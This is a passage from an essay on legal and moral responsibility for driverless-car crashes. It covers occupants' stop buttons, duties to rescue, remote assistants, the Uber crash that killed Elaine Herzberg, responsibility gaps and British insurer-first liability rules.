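The answer could also change if the crowd were attacking the car. Stopping might then endanger the occupant, and nobody is obliged to risk their own safety to rescue strangers. But if the car were about to run someone over, the occupant would need a strong reason to let it continue.

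### A pedestrian stepping out suddenly

If a pedestrian steps out a few metres ahead, even an occupant who sees them has no duty to stop the car, because there is no time to act. Footage from inside the car may show the occupant looking alarmed a second before the impact, but this doesn't mean they had time to press the stop button.

An occupant may have a duty to act after a collision. EU rules require a car that has been in an accident to aim to stop, but a system that never recognised a pedestrian might not detect the collision either. An occupant who knows the car has hit someone should stop it if it drives on, then call the emergency services and tell the company where the person is.

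### A sleeping rider

A sleeping passenger has no duty to stop the car because they don't know about the danger. They are also not at fault for falling asleep if the service is supposed to be safe without their help. A passenger woken by the sound of the car hitting cones could then have a duty to stop it, but it would be unfair to expect quick judgement from someone who does not yet know where they are.

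Riders fall asleep often enough that Austin's police and firefighters call the incidents "sleepers". The city recorded 99 emergency calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 in 2025. The companies do not publish figures, so it is impossible to calculate what share of riders fall asleep. The call counts also leave out riders who woke up unaided.

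The car may have driven faultlessly in the cases that reach the emergency services. Ditto Kasendar's six-minute trip in Los Angeles ended nearly an hour before firefighters opened the car door. A remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911, as company procedures often require when a passenger does not respond.

The remote assistant's position is rather like that of a rider who suspects that the car has missed something. Calling for help is easy and may save a life, but most of the calls turn out to be unnecessary, and they burden other people. Austin's dispatchers treat the incident as a possible heart attack if the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, says that only about 3 per cent of the calls end with a trip to hospital and that they occupy crews needed elsewhere.

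Assistants should not wait longer before calling, because three per cent is a high chance of a medical emergency. An assistant looking at a motionless person on a screen cannot tell whether the person is ill or asleep. Companies could reduce needless calls by giving assistants better information, such as readings from a breathing sensor, or by sending their own employees to wake people who are clearly only asleep.

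The incidents also show that a stop button is a limited safety measure. A company cannot count on riders to stop its cars if many of those riders are travelling home late at night after a party.

### A child travelling alone

A six-year-old alone in a driverless car has no duty to stop it, but a 15-year-old who sees the car rolling towards someone on the ground probably does, because the situation is obvious and the action simple. Between these ages, the duty depends on whether the child understands the danger, and adults should be slow to blame a frightened child for misjudging it.

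Children should still have a stop control, because a child may be the only person who knows that a sibling's coat is caught in the door. A young child may also press the button out of boredom, but it would be better to connect a member of staff as soon as a child pressed it, and show them the cabin and the road, than to disable it.

The time after a stop may be more dangerous than the stop itself. The EU requirement that occupants can leave a stationary car protects them from fire, but it could also let a young child step out into traffic. An adult therefore needs to talk to the child immediately. If the parents are at work, only the company can do this, and it may be able to detect the problem without a call. In December 2025, Waymo's system detected "unusual activity" in a San Francisco car where a passenger gave birth in the back seat, and a remote assistant checked and found that she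 needed an ambulance.

### A car about to halt on a railway crossing

On a railway crossing, stopping can be the most dangerous thing to do. If a driverless car follows a queue of traffic onto the tracks and starts to slow down, the occupant needs it to keep moving or reverse, but the controls described above offer no command for either.

At a railway crossing, the right action depends on where the car is. If the occupant notices the problem early, commanding a stop would keep the car off the tracks. At 30 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres before stopping if the occupant takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A stop commanded a few metres later could leave the car on the tracks. If it gets stuck there, occupants should get out, move well away from the tracks, and call the emergency number at the crossing or the emergency services before they call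 the company.

CBS News' *Waymo riders defend robotaxis as new incidents raise safety questions in Dallas* describes online videos of Waymo's cars halting near train tracks and stopping in oncoming traffic. Waymo says the stops were controlled and the cars carried no riders. Halting near the tracks may have been correct, but a controlled stop can still be unsafe. A rider would have had to judge whether the stop was safe without knowing why the car had stopped.

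An occupant who pressed the button at the wrong moment on a crossing would deserve little blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, discussing whether to allow driverless cars at all, argue that a choice should be judged by what it was rational to expect at the time. If a friend advises a traveller to fly because flying is safer than going by boat, the advice was good even if the plane crashes. This standard protects from blame both the rider who stops a car unnecessarily and the one who reasonably lets it continue.

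### Passengers and rescuers in existing law

In England and most American states, a passenger in an ordinary car who has no authority over the driver generally has no duty to pedestrians to restrain the driver or shout a warning. A passenger's carelessness mainly affects their own claim for compensation. In the English case of *Owens v Brimmell*, a man went drinking with the driver, accepted a lift home and was injured, and the court reduced his damages by a fifth. American courts have sometimes also faulted injured passengers for saying nothing when they saw a danger the driver had missed.

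Passengers with authority over the driving, however, can be convicted for failing to intervene. In *Du Cros v Lambourne*, reported in 1907, an English court upheld a car owner's conviction over dangerous driving without deciding whether he or a companion had been at the wheel. If she was driving, he had sat beside her and not used his power to stop her. In *Rubie v Faulkner* in 1940, the court upheld the conviction of a learner driver's supervisor who did nothing to prevent a careless manoeuvre.

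These cases suggest that an occupant with a stop button could have more responsibility than an ordinary passenger, especially if they own the car. But both convictions were for aiding someone else's offence, and that reasoning is hard to apply when a computer is driving because there may be no human offender to aid. A robotaxi rider has also agreed only to be carried somewhere, not to supervise the car.

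General duties to rescue vary much more between countries. English law usually imposes no duty to help a stranger, even if helping would be easy, and the same is true in most American states. Vermont, however, requires people who know that someone faces grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance if they can do so without danger to themselves, unless others are already helping. The maximum fine for failing to help is $100.

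France and Germany treat a failure to help as a more serious offence. Under Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code, a person who deliberately fails to help someone in peril, when they could have done so without risk to themselves or others, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine for failing to help when help was necessary and could reasonably be expected.

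These rescue laws share several conditions with the moral duty. The French exception for risk to others would matter on a freeway, where a stop could cause a pile-up, and Vermont's exception would cover a rider who knew that a remote operator was already stopping the car. It is uncertain how courts would apply any of these laws to a stop button, but a rider who knowingly let a car roll over an injured person would be in a much weaker legal position in France than in England.

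### The offence that Britain considered

In 2018, the Law Commissions consulted on whether it should be an offence for a user-in-charge who knows of a risk of serious injury to fail to take reasonable steps to avert it. They called the issue "finely balanced". According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the replies, 49 of 126 respondents supported an offence, 27 opposed it and 50 gave another answer.

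Groups representing pedestrians and cyclists were among those who supported an offence, mostly because they thought it would make roads safer. McLaren Applied Technologies saw little point in having a user-in-charge with no obligation to intervene. *Response to Law Commission Consultation Paper, Automated Vehicles*, from the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, accepted that intervention could sometimes prevent an accident. Intelligent Transport Systems UK wanted to go further and place the responsibility on anyone who knew of the danger and could avert it, including ordinary passengers.

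The supporters disagreed about what the offence should cover. Some wanted to punish only reckless or deliberate inaction, while others thought negligence was enough. Several wanted to go beyond a duty to act and require the user-in-charge to monitor the car at all times.

Opponents mainly feared that the offence would encourage people to intervene when they should not. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, warned that users might misjudge the situation on the road and disrupt a system that was working safely. The insurer Direct Line Group thought users could be liable for damage if they intervened wrongly and could be prosecuted if they did not intervene at all. It also worried that a court would judge a rushed decision with hindsight.

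Much of this opposition concerned people taking over the steering and brakes. A distracted person needs a long time to regain proper control of a moving car, and a stop button avoids that delay. The argument against the offence is therefore weaker for a button than for a steering wheel, but it still applies, because a user can also press a button after misjudging the situation.

The law firm Burges Salmon warned that if only people who know of a danger can be guilty, users have a reason to pay as little attention as possible. Any duty that depends on knowledge has this drawback, but it is probably small, because few passengers would look away from a possible crash to avoid a legal duty when they could be hurt in it.

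The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission eventually decided that an occupant should have no duty to respond to events on the road unless the car issues a transition demand. They accepted that no system could handle everything, but considered some events, such as a plane landing on the motorway, too unlikely to take into account. They expected the car to recognise more common problems, such as floods and emergency vehicles, and ask for help.

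That decision does not rule out punishing extreme cases. The Faculty of Advocates thought that exceptionally blameworthy inaction might already amount to culpable and reckless conduct, a Scottish common law offence. Sally Kyd, a law professor at the University of Leicester, suggested that English law could also deal with a user who deliberately ignored bystanders' shouts. If they are right, a new offence would mainly put pressure on people in less obvious cases.

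### The harm from needless stops

Even rare needless stops add up across a large fleet. If a company's cars gave 50,000 rides a day and one ride in 1,000 included a needless stop, the fleet would make 50 such stops every day. Most would only annoy people, but a stop in a fast lane could cause a crash, and a stop outside a fire station could delay a fire engine.

A safety stop made by the car itself can also create danger. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought regulators should require at least a controlled stop in lane with hazard lights flashing if a user ignored a transition demand. They accepted that such a stop might occasionally be illegal or increase the risk to others. A stop commanded by an occupant could carry the same risks.

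Weightmans, a law firm, proposed making it an offence to intervene while the car is driving itself. This would deter pranksters, but it would also make a rider hesitate to stop the car when an injured person was under the bumper. Penalising only people who press the button as a joke would do less damage. Companies can also design the car to reduce the harm a stop can cause. For example, it could slow down and switch on its hazard lights while it looks for a safer place to stop, and stop immediately if the occupant presses the button again.

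### Trusting the car too much

A rider who sees a danger may assume that the car has detected it too. This is reasonable after 50 uneventful trips. The car has sensors on every side, it reacts faster than a person, and many of its odd manoeuvres turn out to have a good explanation. But a rider who watches it drift towards some cones might wait too long for it to correct itself.

The law firm Mills & Reeve feared that the user and the driving system might each act as though the other were ultimately responsible for safety. The company is partly responsible for a passenger's trust because it has advertised a car that needs no help, so it would be unfair to blame passengers for trusting it. That trust is a good excuse for not stopping the car when the situation is ambiguous, but a poor one when people outside are pointing at someone under the car.

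Clear instructions would help riders who hesitate. Before the trip, the company could explain what each button does and say that nobody will be charged for an honest mistake. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to write instructions for occupants about failures and requests from the car. However, its list of those who must have access to the manual includes the owner, the transport service and the authorities, but not the occupants. Occupants must receive only "adequate information" where safe operation requires it, and instructions left in a manual at the company's office would not help a frightened passenger.

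### Whether a stop button creates a duty

An occupant who has a stop button can no longer claim to have had no power to act, but the button does not create the other conditions. A rider who never looks up can stop the car but does not know about the danger, so the button does not make that rider a supervisor.

Railways have long had a similar arrangement. Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868 required companies to give passengers on longer non-stop journeys a way to alert the train's staff. It set a fine for using the alarm without good cause, but no penalty for failing to use it. A passenger who saw someone hanging from a carriage door surely had a moral duty to raise the alarm, but nobody thought that having an alarm made passengers responsible for watching the line.

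Companies nevertheless have an incentive to argue that the button transfers responsibility to the rider. Waymo's support staff can see inside the cabin, so after a crash the company might have footage of a rider looking straight at the road. It could then argue that the rider saw the danger and chose not to act. The rider would have little evidence to rebut this. The EU rules require the car to record when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but not when an occupant requests one. If the rider pressed the button and the car did not respond, the required record might not show that the button was pressed.

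Regulators should therefore require cars to record every press of the button and what the car did in response, and let the rider see the record. They should also ignore the button when deciding whether a car is safe enough to carry passengers. A company that could count on riders to catch its mistakes would have less reason to fix them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the Los Angeles Times that companies lose much of their incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. He was talking about cities whose ambulance crews wake sleeping passengers, but companies could lose the same incentive if passengers took on the responsibility.

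## Blame, punishment and compensation when nobody intervenes

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car still needed a human, so Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over if the system failed.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, and it could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard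 braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if the crash was already unavoidable.

Uber was relying on Vasquez to deal with such an emergency. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

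Uber had also removed other protections. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber had caught 18 drivers using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

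The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber was blameless or thought it was at fault but had committed no crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family years earlier (Fortune, 2019).

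So Vasquez was punished, while the company dealt with the family's claim. Her conviction seems fair if the NTSB's account is right. Watching was her job, she had a brake pedal, and she did not see Herzberg because she was looking elsewhere. The objection from false blame does not apply to her, because she had a real chance to act. Her best excuse is that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and she had already completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode, but this would excuse a lapse in attention much more than it would excuse watching television.

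Her lawyers, however, said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a work phone, and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat. If so, her work for Uber distracted her, and Uber deserves more of the blame. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial settled the question.

Punishing nobody at Uber is harder to defend. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. But the NTSB investigates to prevent future crashes and does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

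### What the case implies for remote staff

At Vasquez's sentencing, the prosecutor said she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Nobody in a robotaxi control room has that job on an ordinary trip. Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty, so a prosecutor could not fairly accuse an agent of failing to watch the car that crashed.

A company could create a job closer to hers by paying someone to watch cars remotely with a stop button. Whether it would be fair to punish that person for missing a danger would depend on how many cars they had to watch. A job with ten screens requires them to look away from at least nine at any moment.

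A remote assistant who answers a question carelessly is a more likely defendant. If a child had been crossing in front of the school bus in Austin when the assistant answered "No", a prosecutor would have had to ask what the assistant could see. Similarly, in Vasquez's case, Polk thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and wanted an expert to work out what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

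A remote worker sees the scene mainly through video on a screen, so the company's log should preserve that video with any delay or blur. An investigator who had only the car's sharper original recording might blame the worker for missing something that never appeared on the screen.

Investigators should also look at staffing. Uber told the NTSB that moving to one employee per car let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of safety and gave the remaining driver more to do. A robotaxi company that doubles the number of cars per agent makes a similar choice. A manager who makes that choice despite warnings may be more to blame for a rushed answer than the agent who gives it.

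### The responsibility gap

Vasquez was at least a plausible person to blame. Suppose instead that a driverless car hits a road worker in a closed lane. Nobody was watching, the car sent no request for help, and the engineers had tested it with reasonable care. It may then be unfair to blame anyone.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argued that the makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for all of it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow similarly argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, nobody could fairly blame its programmers, the commander who sent it or the weapon itself.

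Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reply that engineers and organisations can prevent the gap through design. They also begin with weapons but extend the idea to self-driving cars. In their view, having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information, options or mental capacity to respond properly. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the outcome without really controlling it.

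Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to good reasons for acting differently. A person acting under the influence of a powerful drug or a phobia may fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the theory into two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

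**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A car that slowed for road workers only when they stood next to orange cones would have the same fault.

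The **tracing** requirement is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (2021) adds that this person needs a "proper moral and technical understanding" of the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

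With machines, someone other than the user may have made the earlier decision that led to a collision. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow them to avoid a collision. If the pilot makes every reasonable check but a hidden design fault still prevents them from avoiding one, the designers may be responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that users can check.

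Uber's car failed the tracking condition because it could not treat someone crossing the road mid-block as a pedestrian. The tracing condition is a reason to examine Vasquez's superiors as well as her. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, so people in the company knew about the danger, but the software could not predict it. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager to identify this mismatch.

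### When each person understands only a part

The tracing condition is harder to apply when several people each supervise a little. Suppose a driverless taxi enters a closed lane at night and hits a road worker:

- The rider saw the cones but assumed that the car had seen them too.
- The remote assistant could have stopped the car but received no alert.
- An engineer knew that the software sometimes misread closed lanes, but did not know that this car was near one.
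- The manager who set the staffing levels knew how busy the assistants were, but had never heard of the software's weakness.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) also notes that responsibility and control may be spread across government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. In the taxi example, no single person has the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Combining what each person knew does not satisfy the condition either, because nobody combined it before the crash.

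The condition is still useful here because it shows before a crash that the service is badly organised. It is less useful afterwards, because finding that nobody understood the system does not identify who is to blame. The best candidates are the people who launched the service without assigning anyone to tell the control room what the engineer knew. They had the time and authority to assign that job, and people in the company already knew about the roadworks problem.

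A company could also meet the condition on paper by naming an executive who "understands the system" and signs a form each year. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that merely involving a person does not make them effective, particularly when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities. A good test is whether the executive had the information and authority to keep the fleet away from roadworks the week before. If not, the company has only named someone to take the blame.

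Even with careful design, some crashes will result from faults that no reasonable person would have found. It is then better to accept that nobody is to blame than to pick someone to punish, provided that the injured person can be compensated without anyone being found at fault.

### How people divide blame between human and machine

Juries and the public may not divide blame the way philosophers recommend. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, ran three online studies in 2017 with about 2,500 participants in the United States. Participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most stories, one driver controlled the car and another monitored it, ready to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death.

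When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving needlessly into a pedestrian, participants blamed that driver heavily, whether human or machine. The results changed when the car was heading for a pedestrian and nobody corrected it. The table gives the second study's average combined ratings of blame and causation for those stories.

| Who was driving | Rating for the human | Rating for the car or its maker |
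|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 76 | 36 |
| Human, with a machine monitoring | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, with a human monitoring | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone, with a human passenger | 33 | 76 |

The machine's rating was lower when it shared control with a human, even though it had made the same mistake. In the first study, a machine driver scored 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's ability does not explain the difference.

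Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when both human and machine fail, and that safety regulation may be needed to make up for it. However, their participants read only a few sentences, while real jurors hear days of testimony. The effect also disappeared in the third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five and it was less clear what counted as a mistake.

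The crash that killed Herzberg resembles the stories in which a machine drives and a human monitors, but it does not confirm the finding because the television show gave people a separate reason to blame Vasquez.

In the table, a passenger with no control scored 33, which is high for someone who could do nothing, while a human who was supposed to monitor the car scored 70. If jurors saw a rider with a stop button as a monitor, they might blame the rider more and the company less. The effect would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because the humans in the stories had the job of monitoring and a rider does not.

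People may also blame those who feel responsible because of their profession. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* surveyed 34 fire service staff at one station in Himeji, Japan. The staff imagined a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For an emergency trip, the figures were 19, nine and six.

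The staff trusted the ambulance less on emergency trips, but 30 of the 34 named the same party for both kinds of trip. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave them about 85 per cent of the responsibility on average. These respondents were judging a job like their own, so their answers may reflect a sense of professional duty rather than a view about who could have prevented the crash. One station is too small a sample to generalise to ambulance crews, let alone taxi passengers. Still, one respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving.

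### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

British law lets an injured person receive compensation before anyone has settled who was to blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, and someone suffers damage as a result, the vehicle's insurer must pay. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, explains that the injured person should not have to prove that a driver or the software was negligent. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

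Suppose a software fault causes a driverless taxi to injure a cyclist, whose losses come to £200,000. The taxi's insurer pays the cyclist and then tries to recover the money from the developer. If a contractor's remote assistant had also given the car a careless answer, the insurer might seek part of the money from the contractor. The insurer still has to prove the fault, but it can afford engineers and lawyers, and the cyclist does not have to wait for the result.

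The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame. An insurer might have argued for a reduction in a case like Herzberg's, because she crossed outside a crosswalk and the NTSB thought drugs had possibly impaired her judgement. If the cyclist was a quarter to blame, the insurer would pay £150,000.

Separating payment from blame is also fairer to the people who might be accused. If a court can compensate the cyclist without finding someone at fault, it has less reason to do so and can keep punishment for people who deserve it. When nobody was at fault, the insurer pays and spreads the loss through premiums, much as in the shared fund that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept.

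When an insurer compensates the victim, a careless developer may escape the cost. Proving a software fault could cost more than a small claim is worth, so an insurer might pay a cyclist £3,000 for a broken wrist and never try to recover the money from the developer. The taxi operator, which may be unable to fix the software, would then pay higher premiums. The regulator therefore still needs to impose penalties.

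### London's supervised robotaxis

The robotaxi rides that Uber and Wayve launched in London in September 2026 may fall outside this rule. Under the 2018 Act, a car counts as driving itself only if it is in a mode where nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. London's robotaxis carry a safety driver whose job is to monitor the car and intervene. The law firm Anthony Gold concludes that the driver's role would appear to exclude the insurer's automatic liability, although the answer depends on how the car is operating and exactly what the driver has to do.

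If it is correct, an injured person has to make an ordinary claim. This is fairly straightforward if the safety driver was looking at a phone, because the claim is much like one against any careless motorist. It is much harder if the car swerved without warning and the safety driver had half a second to react. The driver was probably not negligent, so the injured person may have to show that the car was defective or that a company was careless, which may require sensor recordings and software logs that the companies hold.

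Someone hit by a car with a safety driver could find it harder to get compensation than someone hit by an authorised car with nobody at the wheel, even if the same software made the same mistake. Safety drivers are there to protect the public, so their presence should not weaken an injured person's claim. Parliament could avoid this by making the insurer pay first whenever the automated system was engaged, whether or not someone was monitoring it.

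### Operator error or product defect

Koopman proposes that the companies settle their shares among themselves, so an injured person would not have to distinguish an operator's mistake from a product defect. They would have the same redress as if a human driver had driven the same way. Koopman also rejects the industry's claim that the computer is responsible for safety decisions, because a computer is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care.

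The British rule does most of what Koopman demands where it applies. It goes further in one respect, because Koopman is concerned with cars that obviously misbehave, whereas a British insurer has to pay even if the car did nothing that would count as negligent in a human driver. But the British rule depends on who or what was controlling the car, the kind of question Koopman wants to spare victims.

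| What happened in Britain | Does the insurer have to pay without proof of fault? | What the injured person would probably have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised driverless taxi misread the road | Yes | That the car caused the injury while driving itself |
| The taxi acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer | Probably, because the car was still driving itself | The same |
| A remote operator was steering the taxi | Probably not, because a person was controlling it | That the operator was negligent or the equipment defective |
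| A supervised robotaxi crashed and its safety driver had time to brake | Probably not | That the safety driver was negligent |
| A supervised robotaxi crashed and its safety driver had no time to brake | Probably not | That the car was defective or a company negligent |

An injured pedestrian in Britain needs to know whether the software or a remote operator was steering to decide which kind of claim to bring, but cannot tell by looking. When Tesla's remote operator drove a car into a metal fence in Austin in 2025, the public did not learn until the following May that a person had been in control. According to Anthony Gold's article, the law will probably require insurers, manufacturers and operators to give claimants evidence of who was in control early. Until then, it would be fairer to presume that the car was driving itself unless the company produces records showing otherwise, and to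 make the insurer pay in either case.
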